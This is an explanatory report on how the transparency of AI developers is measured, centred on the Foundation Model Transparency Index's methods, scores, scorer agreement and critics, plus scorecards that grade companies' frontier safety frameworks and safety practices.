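# How the transparency of AI developers is assessed, and what the developers leave undisclosed

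## What developers can disclose, and how outsiders can check it

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that other people then adapt to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies that build these models mostly decide what the public learns about them, including where the training data came from, how much computing power the training took, which dangers the company tested for, and how people now use the models. Researchers, auditors and legislators have developed several ways to measure how much the companies disclose, but fewer ways to check whether the disclosures are true.

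A business thinking of building a product on Grok 3, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, would want to know whether the training data included copyrighted work that might bring a lawsuit. A researcher who studies bias would ask which languages and kinds of website the data came from, and a regulator would ask whether it contained personal information. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring of the major developers, gives xAI zero on all 20 of its questions about Grok 3's training data. The closest thing to an answer was a passage in xAI's privacy policy that allows the company to use what people type into the service to develop and improve it. The Index team judged that this did not settle whether the model was trained on such material or, if it was, which products the material came from.

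In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into the company that controls European users' data on the social network X, to determine whether personal data in their public posts was lawfully used to train the Grok models. Businesses and researchers can't open such an inquiry and have to rely on what xAI publishes, which has since grown a little. By July 2026 xAI had filed its first summary of training content under EU law, for a later model, Grok 4.5. It reported more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of text and answered "yes" to all six categories of source on the European Commission's form. But *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* (2026) points out that this top size band has no upper limit, so Grok 4.5 shares it with an open model of only three billion parameters, and that nobody has audited the figures.

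### Developers, transparency and openness

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines foundation models as models that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can support many different applications. EU law calls them general-purpose AI models. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model. A bank that uses someone else's model for its customer-service chat is not a developer, and it depends on the developer for much of what it knows about the model.

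Transparency means public access to information about a developer's practices. Openness means public access to the model itself, at least to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns against treating the two words as synonyms, as people often do. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, but the weights do not come with a list of the training data or a record of energy use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave the developers of these three models an average of 30 points out of 100. Two other open developers, IBM (for Granite 3.3) and AI21 Labs (for Jamba-1.6), averaged 81. Open developers score better than closed ones as a group, but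 open weights are not a reliable sign that a developer is transparent.

A developer can be transparent about bad conduct. A company that admits to paying its data workers less than a living wage still earns the point for disclosing it, as Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's founders, explained in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). The reasoning is that lawmakers have to see a practice before deciding whether to forbid it.

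### From data to use

Wan and colleagues sort what a developer could disclose into three groups: upstream (the resources that go into a model), model (its properties, testing and release) and downstream (its use and effects). The first upstream resource is data. A developer may take existing public datasets, crawl the web, license collections from publishers, reuse what customers type into its products, pay people to write or label examples, or generate examples with another model. For each of these, it could name its largest sources. It could also disclose how website owners can block its crawler, what it pays for licences, and where its data workers live and what they earn. Developers then filter the data to remove duplicates and harmful content, and could describe the filters and the size and languages of what remains. The Index team accepts a size given to one significant figure.

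The next stage is pre-training, in which the model acquires its broad base of information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer could disclose the number and type of chips, the energy and water they consumed, the cost, and, most importantly, the training compute, counted in FLOPs (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies should start with compute because they already know the figure and could publish it at once. When xAI announced Grok 3, it said it had trained the model with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", but did not state how much compute those models had used. Stanford CRFM gave xAI no credit for this, but did award it the point for disclosing that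 it had used its own computers.

In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. The developer could disclose which skills it was targeting and whether it used another model as a teacher. The use of a teacher model is relevant to who is answerable for the result. Many models with downloadable weights get part of their behaviour from training on other AI systems' outputs or feedback. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) identifies the lack of disclosure about this influence as one of the main weaknesses of current documentation.

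Developers test their models during training and up to release. To interpret a test score, an outside researcher needs the prompts and code to repeat the test. The researcher also needs to know the train-test overlap, which is the share of the test's questions that the model saw in training, because a high score on familiar questions may reflect memory more than skill. When a test concerns a danger, the names of any outside testers and a measurement of how much the safeguards reduced the danger also matter.

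People seldom use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. A developer could describe its model in full and still leave out the filters and the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before the user's first message. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) notes that some readers also want to know about the company itself, such as who on its board is responsible for risk.

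Developers may also use a model well before they release it to the public. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. They want developers to disclose what these models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that public knowledge of this internal use is especially limited.

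After a model is released, disclosure concerns its use and effects rather than how the company built it. A developer could publish how many people use the model, in which countries and for what purposes; which government contracts the company holds; how often it enforces its usage rules; and what abuse it finds. Allison-Hope and Wallace cite Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026, whose cases include a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards.

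### The documents

When developers publish this information, most of it appears in four kinds of document. The oldest is the model card, which researchers proposed in 2019 as a structured summary of a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Companies now often call it a system card. In principle a system card covers the whole product and a model card covers only the model, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that in practice each tends to include material that belongs in the other. The card is usually the main public account of a leading model's tests, risks and safeguards.

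No common standard governs what goes into a model card. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a large survey in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often incomplete or absent. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* compared models' total downloads with the number of governance-related keywords in their cards. Downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in keyword counts, which instead varied with the company that wrote the card. Counting keywords is a crude measure of quality, but the result fits the wider pattern. A card's contents depend on its publisher's habits, so cards from different companies are hard to compare.

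A technical report is closer to a scientific paper and describes the model's design, training and test results. Developers do not always produce one. According to Stanford HAI, Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and Google was so late with the report and model card for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took up the matter, because the company had publicly committed to publishing them.

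The other two documents, frontier safety frameworks and risk reports, are about danger. In a frontier safety framework, a developer announces in advance which hazardous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The number of companies with such a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). xAI, one of these companies, last revised its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) on 30 December, three weeks after the Index team had scored it at zero on all 20 questions about Grok 3's data. Having a policy on catastrophic risk therefore does not show that a company is open about anything else. A framework also covers only what a developer intends to do. Developers describe what they believe they have achieved in a risk report, which gives their judgement of how dangerous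 their models are at a given date and the evidence for it.

### Public or confidential, stated or checked

A developer can disclose something without telling the public. Some regulations require companies to send periodic reports privately to officials, and Charnock and colleagues designed their list of disclosures for both these reports and published system cards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the word "transparency" for information that goes only to a regulator or to business customers. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word for full publication, which is clearer. Confidential disclosure may protect people well if the official who receives the report reads it and has the power to act, but it doesn't inform a business that is deciding whether to build on Grok.

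Disclosing a claim does not show that it is true. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming a specific claim, such as a figure for training compute. The company's own staff are best placed to do this because they have the records, but they also have an interest in the answer. Independent assessors have no such interest, but most lack the records and must rely on published information and the product that everyone else can use. With only these sources, they can seldom establish the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened an unwelcome result.

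Both public and private disclosures can go unchecked. xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 is public and unchecked, and a private report to a regulator may be just as unchecked. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would read confidential records and publish their conclusions. The public would then get a checked statement without the evidence behind it, and would have to trust the auditor instead of the company. Bommasani and colleagues call an approach that combines these methods "trust but verify", in which companies publish under clear standards, outside evaluators test the claims, and the law protects employees who report that a claim is false.

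### Measuring what is missing

Assessors of transparency mostly have to interpret missing information rather than check claims. If a system card reports no test for some danger, the developer may never have run the test, may have withheld a result it disliked, or may have published the result on a page the assessor did not find. Official forms do not remove this ambiguity. Google answered only three of the six questions about sources on the EU's training-data form, and *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* rightly counts the blanks as "not stated" rather than "no". Access to the company's records does not fully solve the problem, because an auditor cannot easily tell whether they have seen every relevant file. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem.

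Financial reporting has a rule for deciding which omissions count. Information is material, and a company must disclose it, if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. This rule is hard to apply to AI because, as Allison-Hope and Wallace explain, the users of AI disclosures make very different decisions. Benchmark scores, for example, may help a researcher or a customer but be of little use to an investor. Any list of what a developer ought to publish therefore involves a judgement about which users it should serve.

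Outsiders have five ways to find out what developers disclose and what they withhold. They can check each developer against a fixed list and count the gaps, as the Index team does with its 100 yes-or-no indicators. They can ask the company, though it may not reply. Of the 13 developers in the 2025 Index, seven submitted reports on themselves, and Wan and colleagues had to compile the other six. They can infer an undisclosed fact, with some margin of error, from how the model behaves or from traces of how it was built. They can inspect internal records with the company's permission, generally under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees. Finally, legislators can compel disclosure, as California and the EU have done for summaries of training data. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) cautions that many people who want to govern AI in the public interest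 may not appreciate how limited those mandates are.

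## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a company

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Wan and colleagues, who wrote the third, call the index one of the only measures of AI companies, rather than AI models, that has been tracked over time. The December 2025 edition, the latest on the project's results page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), covers 13 companies and their flagship models as of May 2025.

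A company gets one point for each of the 100 yes-or-no indicators on which it has disclosed enough. IBM has 95 points, the highest total in any edition. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney have 14 each, and the average is 40.69. The score does not depend on how important the missing information is or whether the disclosed information is true.

### From a list of questions to a total

The list contains 34 upstream indicators, 30 about the model and 36 downstream. The team drafted it between January and March 2025, and its advisory board and outside researchers then reviewed it. Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. Many cover only the biggest items, such as the five largest sources of licensed data or the five largest government contracts. In earlier editions, the team asked for everything and got no information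 on several topics, so after talking to the companies, it settled for asking about the most important part.

In late April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write reports answering all 100 questions about their flagship models. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, which sells AI to businesses. The team added six that it considered too significant to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) and wrote their reports itself. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they have no score. A year earlier, 14 of 19 companies had agreed to write reports, so the share fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

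Each participating company chose its own flagship model, with guidance to consider how much it had spent on the model, how capable the model was and how much it affected society. In the index's second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) had already warned that a company could pick whichever model it had documented best, and that outsiders could not see enough of its operations to challenge the choice.

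The companies had four weeks to write their reports, or six if they asked. They could include facts they had never published, which became public with the report. For the other six companies, the team searched websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and filings with regulators. It used only what each company itself had published, so a newspaper story that the company had never confirmed did not count.

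The team also built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and had it search separately for the same six companies' disclosures, with up to ten web searches per indicator. For each company, the agent found relevant material that the human searchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators (13 on average) and missed material that they had found on 4 to 16 (8 on average). It did best on downstream questions, where the evidence is scattered over many pages, and added almost nothing on upstream questions, which require close reading of a few technical documents. Experts had to remove passages that looked relevant but were not. Claude 4 was one of the models under assessment, but the agent's results for Anthropic (13 additions, 9 misses) were similar to those for the other companies.

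The team merged both sets of findings and decided every score without the agent. The comparison also showed that human experts who spent weeks on the task had overlooked something on about one indicator in eight.

Two members of the team then scored each report independently and resolved their disagreements through discussion. All 13 companies, including those that had not taken part, received their draft scores and had a week to make a first response. Many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19 points. The average before the companies replied must therefore have been about 31, so nearly a quarter of the final figure came from this stage. Stanford CRFM (2025) has published all 13 finished reports, so anyone can compare a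 score with the evidence for it.

### How a company earns a point

To earn the point for training hardware, a company has to disclose the type and amount of the main hardware it used to build the model. Meta reported that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million GPU hours on Nvidia H100 chips, where a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. Meta didn't get the point because this gives the type of hardware but not the amount. Running 10,000 chips for a month or 5,000 for two would both take about 7.4 million GPU hours. AI21 Labs wrote that it had trained Jamba on about 1,500 processors, some 60 per cent of them from Nvidia and the rest from Google. It got the point because it disclosed both type and amount, although the figure was round and the company had been more exact the year before.

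A company can also earn a point without having the information. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used, and one that sells only to businesses may not know what those businesses' customers do with the model. In the 2025 edition, the team began awarding the point if a company says it lacks the information and names the party it depends on to provide it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point if the company is clear about the obligation.

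This rule is fair to small developers and helps regulators work out whom to ask next. It also means that a company can earn a point either by disclosing information or by explaining that it doesn't have it. Writer has all five points for usage data, yet Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM had explained that the businesses deploying their models do not pass this information on. A reader who sees "100%" beside Writer's name could easily think that the company publishes its usage figures. A company must, however, say that it lacks the information, and not just refer to somebody else. AI21 Labs referred to its computing providers' sustainability programmes without stating that it lacked the figures, and Wan and colleagues count it among the ten companies that disclose none of the key facts about environmental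 impact.

The table below gives the results. The 2024 scores are calculated from the year-on-year changes that the Index team published, and the last column gives an alternative average, explained in the discussion of weighting below. One passage in the preprint of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but only scores of 46 and 31 produce the published average.

| Company | Model scored in 2025 | Author of the 2025 report | 2024 score | 2025 score | Equal average of 15 topics, 2025 (%) |
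|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 64 | 95 | 93 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 56 | 72 | 69 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | Company | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 51 | 46 | 52 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 47 | 41 | 40 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 41 | 39 | 42 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 49 | 35 | 38 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | – | 32 | 33 |
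| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 60 | 31 | 37 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | – | 26 | 29 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | 55 | 18 | 20 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | – | 14 | 16 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | – | 14 | 17 |

Companies did worst on upstream questions, averaging 9.2 points out of 34, and best on downstream ones, averaging 17.8 out of 36.

### How far the scorers agree

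The two scorers each rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, making 1,300 decisions apiece. They agreed on all but 138, or 89.4 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent in both earlier editions.

Some of this agreement would arise by chance. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that both scorers awarded points at random at the average rate of 40.69 per cent. They would both award a point on 0.4069² of the items, or 16.6 per cent, and both refuse one on 0.5931², or 35.2 per cent. They would therefore agree on about 52 per cent of the items without reading a word. The usual correction takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

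(0.894 − 0.517) ÷ (1 − 0.517) ≈ 0.78

On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average rate of 40.69 per cent dates from after the companies had replied, but the scorers' disagreements date from before the replies, when the rate was nearer 31 per cent. Using the lower rate raises chance agreement to 57 per cent and reduces the corrected figure to 0.75. The same calculation for the 2024 edition, using its final average, gives 0.70. The scorers seem to have become more consistent, perhaps because the 2025 definitions are more specific.

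This is good agreement for a task that requires so much judgement, but it isn't high enough to reliably rank companies with close scores. The scorers had to discuss between ten and eleven items per company to reach agreement. Google is only two points ahead of Amazon, and DeepSeek one ahead of Meta, so two other scorers might well have put them in a different order. The gap between OpenAI and IBM is too large for any plausible amount of disagreement to explain.

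Agreement between scorers also does not rule out errors caused by missing documents. Both scorers worked from the same report, so if it omitted a relevant document, they would agree on the wrong answer. The experiment with the AI agent is better evidence about such omissions, and it suggests that human searches miss a good deal. The risk is greatest for the six companies whose reports the team wrote. Anthropic and DeepSeek reduced this risk by responding to their draft scores.

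### What the weighting does

Every indicator is worth one point, so releasing a model's weights counts for as much as publishing a change log, although the team did not intend to imply that the two matter equally. How much a topic counts depends on how many indicators the team wrote for it. There are 12 on how developers acquire data, nine on computing power and four on the model's design and properties.

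Some indicators also depend on one another. One covers the main sources of licensed data, and another covers what the developer paid for each. A company that keeps its sources secret can hardly disclose the payments, so it loses two points for a single decision, which widens the gaps between companies' scores.

Wan and colleagues also publish percentages for 15 major topics, which allows another weighting. If each topic counts equally, a question from a four-question topic is worth three times as much as one of the 12 questions on acquiring data. The last column of the table shows the result. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Anthropic keep the top four places, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI stay at the bottom. In the middle, Amazon overtakes Google and Meta overtakes DeepSeek.

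The changed weights are only part of the reason, because the 15 topics also leave out 11 of the 100 indicators, including those on data processing, training methods and accountability. On the other 89, Google and Amazon have 35 points each, and Meta leads DeepSeek by 31 to 27. Google's two-point lead over Amazon in the published ranking therefore comes entirely from the 11 omitted indicators, as does DeepSeek's one-point lead over Meta. The choice of indicators matters at least as much as their weights, so the companies between about 30 and 46 points are better treated as a group than as a ranking.

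### The critics of 2023

About a week after the first edition came out in October 2023, EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, published a long attack on it. EleutherAI complained mainly that the Index measured how well a company documents a commercial product, while researchers understand transparency as access to the data, model and evaluation procedures they need to repeat the work. By EleutherAI's count, direct access to weights and data was worth 3 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 had received half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made GPT-4.

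EleutherAI also accused the team of factual errors. The Index had given 53 points to BLOOM-Z, an open model from the BigScience research collaboration, but EleutherAI rescored it at 85. The model had lost one point for not naming the owner of the computers, although the developers had named the owner in a paper linked at the start of the model's documentation. More than ten other questions made no sense for a research project. For example, the developers could not report how many people the model affected, because they had released it for anyone to download and did not monitor its use.

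The critics acknowledged an interest in the matter, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. They also made mistakes. Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, posted an earlier version of the critique that put BLOOM-Z at 87, and EleutherAI later conceded that an earlier version had overlooked the point the Index gave for full access to a model. Their complaint about missed documents still looks sound. In 2024 Hugging Face, one of the organisations behind BLOOM-Z, and its partners wrote their own report on another open model, StarCoder, and scored 85, the highest total that year. This is not a direct test, because StarCoder is a different model, but it fits what the AI agent found in its 2025 search.

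In replies quoted in EleutherAI's post, the Index team pointed out that a developer who releases weights openly scores on six indicators. EleutherAI found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, scored on five of the six. The team also said it would award points to a developer who declared that it did not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything they might one day be accused of. Bommasani and colleagues kept the requirement for explicit statements in 2024, arguing that it lets anyone repeat the scoring without guessing what a developer meant. They also refused companies' requests to mark some questions "not applicable", since the scoring allows only yes or no.

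The 2025 edition met several of these objections. All 13 developers it scored are companies, so the objection about research collaborations such as BigScience no longer arises. EleutherAI had said that the energy questions penalised developers who rent their computers, and the rule on naming whoever holds the information helps them. Points are also harder to earn. In the first two editions, the scorers usually rounded up when an answer deserved half a point, and a company could get credit for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities that it deliberately improved in post-training. OpenAI received no points for basic information about o3, which is closer to the score EleutherAI thought GPT-4 deserved. The team has also begun to report how much scores rise after companies reply, as EleutherAI had asked. It still publishes no margin of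 error, and open weights are still worth one point.

EleutherAI's most serious prediction was that companies would learn to play the game. It expected large firms to hire people to write documents that matched the checklist and taught nobody anything, while small developers fell behind. The second half of this has not happened. Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups, came second and third in 2025, ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta. On the final scores, the six established technology firms average 41 points and the seven start-ups 40. (Wan and colleagues give 46 and 36, figures that their own final scores do not reproduce.)

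It is harder to judge whether companies tailor their answers to the checklist. In 2025 the team supplied an example of a good answer for every indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the example's format. IBM may be gaming the Index or simply following instructions. Many of its answers have real content, including a breakdown of what its model cost. But the risk results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are labeled Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, an earlier version than the Granite 3.3 that the Index scored, so even a complete answer can give readers the wrong figures.

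Wan and colleagues also disclose their interests. The Stanford institutes that house the Index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team states that Klyman stopped contributing before then and that the partnerships did not affect the results. The reports are public, so a sceptic can check the results by rescoring IBM's answers.

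### Which companies score well

Average scores vary widely between kinds of company, but there are only 13 companies and IBM scores far above the rest. The averages below use the scores in the table above, first with IBM and then without it.

| Group | Average score | Average without IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Sells models mainly to businesses (4 companies) | 68.0 | 59.0 |
| Sells to businesses and consumers (7) | 30.3 | 30.3 |
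| Serves mainly consumers (2) | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Releases its flagship's weights (5) | 50.0 | 38.8 |
| Keeps its flagship's weights closed (8) | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| Wrote its own report (7) | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| Had its report written by the Index team (6) | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Excluding IBM shrinks the gap in scores between open and closed developers from 15 points to four. American companies average 43 points and the others 35.5, but without IBM the American average falls to 36.5. A claim that open or American developers are more transparent therefore depends heavily on IBM's score.

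The gap between business models remains. Wan and colleagues attribute it to what customers want. A business that builds a product on somebody else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so before buying it asks about the training data, tests and safeguards, which people choosing a chatbot rarely do. IBM advertises its openness about these things. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit Amazon well, which belongs to the business group and scores 39, less than Google. One company that declined to take part even argued that this sort of transparency did not suit firms with business customers.

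All four companies in the business group wrote their own reports, while only three of the other nine did, and companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not. Even among the companies that wrote their own reports, the four business-focused ones average 68 and the other three (Google, Meta and OpenAI) average 36. Business model therefore still seems to matter, though seven companies are too few to be confident.

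Wan and colleagues say that companies that write their own reports do better partly because they can include facts that no one searching public sources could find. One indicator, for example, covers the organisation chart of the people who build the model, which few companies would otherwise have a reason to publish. Only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point on 59 per cent of the upstream indicators, compared with 17 per cent of the model indicators and 22 per cent of the downstream ones.

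The other reason is that companies willing to fill in a long questionnaire may be more open in general. To test this, the team picked six indicators for which the evidence must already be public, such as open weights, a change log and terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, a difference of about 30 per cent. On the whole Index, the self-reporting companies scored more than twice as much as the others. Real differences in openness probably explain part of the gap, and reporting itself explains much of the rest. xAI's 14 and Meta's 31 are therefore not quite comparable, since Meta had the chance to add new facts and xAI's score depends on what others could find.

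Five of the best-known developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and score between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suspect that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Midjourney and xAI, with 14 points each, match on 88, which is less remarkable because any two companies with that score must match on at least 72.

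### Whether transparency has fallen

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI announced the 2025 result under a headline about declining transparency, but noted that the criteria had changed. Transparency rose and then fell by less than the differences between these averages.

The Index used the same questions in 2023 and 2024, but in 2023 the team searched for public information, and in 2024 the companies wrote reports. According to Bommasani and colleagues, facts that the companies disclosed for the first time during the process added 14.2 points to the 2024 average. These gains were real because the facts became public, but they came from the Index's own questionnaire and do not show that companies had become more forthcoming elsewhere. Improvement was also uneven, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points between the two editions and OpenAI gaining one.

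For the 2025 index, the team kept only nine indicators from 2024 unchanged. It wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Five developers left the index and four joined. The newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored an average of 21.5 points.

The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell about six points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The overall average fell 17 points, and the rest of that drop came from changes in which companies were scored, mainly the addition of four low scorers. The six-point drop itself reflects both changes in what companies disclosed and harder questions.

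Of the nine companies, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16. The other seven all fell, and their average dropped from 54 to 39. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs lost between two and nine points, which the stricter standard alone might explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder questions are less likely to explain these larger losses, because IBM and Writer improved on the same questions.

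Six companies appear in all three editions, and their average score rose from 36 to 54 and then fell to 43. Meta and OpenAI led this group in 2023 but ranked lowest in 2025, with Meta last. AI21 Labs moved from fifth place to first.

Individual answers are the clearest evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs stated that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens using 6.00 × 10²³ FLOPs, and it gave ranges for the electricity used and the carbon emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider but no longer names one. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but its latest report gives only GPU hours, so it did not get the point for hardware.

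Other answers remained but became less detailed. Amazon had explained how it numbered new versions of its Titan models and had promised customers notice and time to switch. For its Nova models, it wrote that it does not publish a versioning protocol, although it assigns each model a life-cycle stage. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had described how the company used human reviewers and automated classifiers to find people who broke its rules, and how it warned, suspended or banned them. The card for o3 mentions little more than that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may violate policy. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful request that Llama 2 should refuse, such as those involving terrorism, self-harm or unqualified medical advice, but published no such list for Llama 4.

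In most of these cases the company released a new model and did not publish the equivalent facts about it, but deleted nothing about the old one. AI21 Labs' 2024 figures, for example, are for Jurassic-2, while its 2025 report covers Jamba. For a customer or regulator who needs to know about the current model, the effect is the same as a deletion.

Mistral's case is different because its 2024 flagship, Mistral 7B, was a model anyone could download, while its 2025 flagship, Mistral Medium 3, has closed weights. Mistral also stopped writing its own report for the Index. Its upstream score fell from 15 points to zero.

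## Scorecards that grade safety policies and promises

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company the same point for disclosing a bad practice as for disclosing a good one. Other assessors try to judge how well companies handle the dangers of their models, but they mostly rely on the same public documents. Their scorecards therefore combine promises to disclose, actual disclosures and good practices, and a company can have any one of these without the others. xAI's safety framework commits it to sharing evaluation results, yet the company released Grok 4 without a model card, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it lacks one safeguard, a written policy requiring it to notify an outside body if a model exceeds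 the company's own limit for unacceptable risk.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They graded the frameworks that 12 companies had published in line with the commitments made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Six other companies, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), had made the same commitments but had not published a framework.

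The study has 65 criteria, which the team adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are acceptable, what it does to reduce them, and who inside the company is responsible. Each criterion has a checklist. The checklist for risk tolerance, for example, covers whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. The company could express this as economic damage for cyberattacks, as a number of deaths for biological weapons, or by describing a scenario.

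A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on most criteria. A score of 0 means it does not mention the subject, 25 means it gives a few details, 50 means it sets out a structured approach with important gaps, and 75 means only minor gaps remain. A sentence beginning "we may consider" scores lower than one beginning "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

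Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The team chose a demanding standard, and the industries that meet it have had decades of practice. The team also calculated that a company matching the best score already achieved on each criterion would get 54 per cent, three times the median, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low results.

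SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which then came third in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. They disclose SaferAI's help and have published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check G42's score for favouritism.

Scores for sharing evaluation results range from 0 to 77 per cent. Anthropic scores 77, OpenAI and Microsoft 64 each, and Google DeepMind 43. All four score much higher here than they do overall, and Microsoft's overall score is only 18. All 12 companies score below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance, so they are evidently readier to promise test results than to say which results would be unacceptable. These scores measure only what companies promise. The team did not consult model cards, so Anthropic's 77 per cent does not show that it published any results.

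### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades for the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

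It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed. The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. The results table gives OpenAI a C for its average of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 that represents a C+, although the report's text calls it a C+. The table below gives both letters and numbers.

| Company | Overall grade (average) | Information sharing | Answered the survey | Publishes system prompts | Publishes a behaviour specification |
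|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Yes | No | Promised |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | No | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | No | Some | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | No | No | No |

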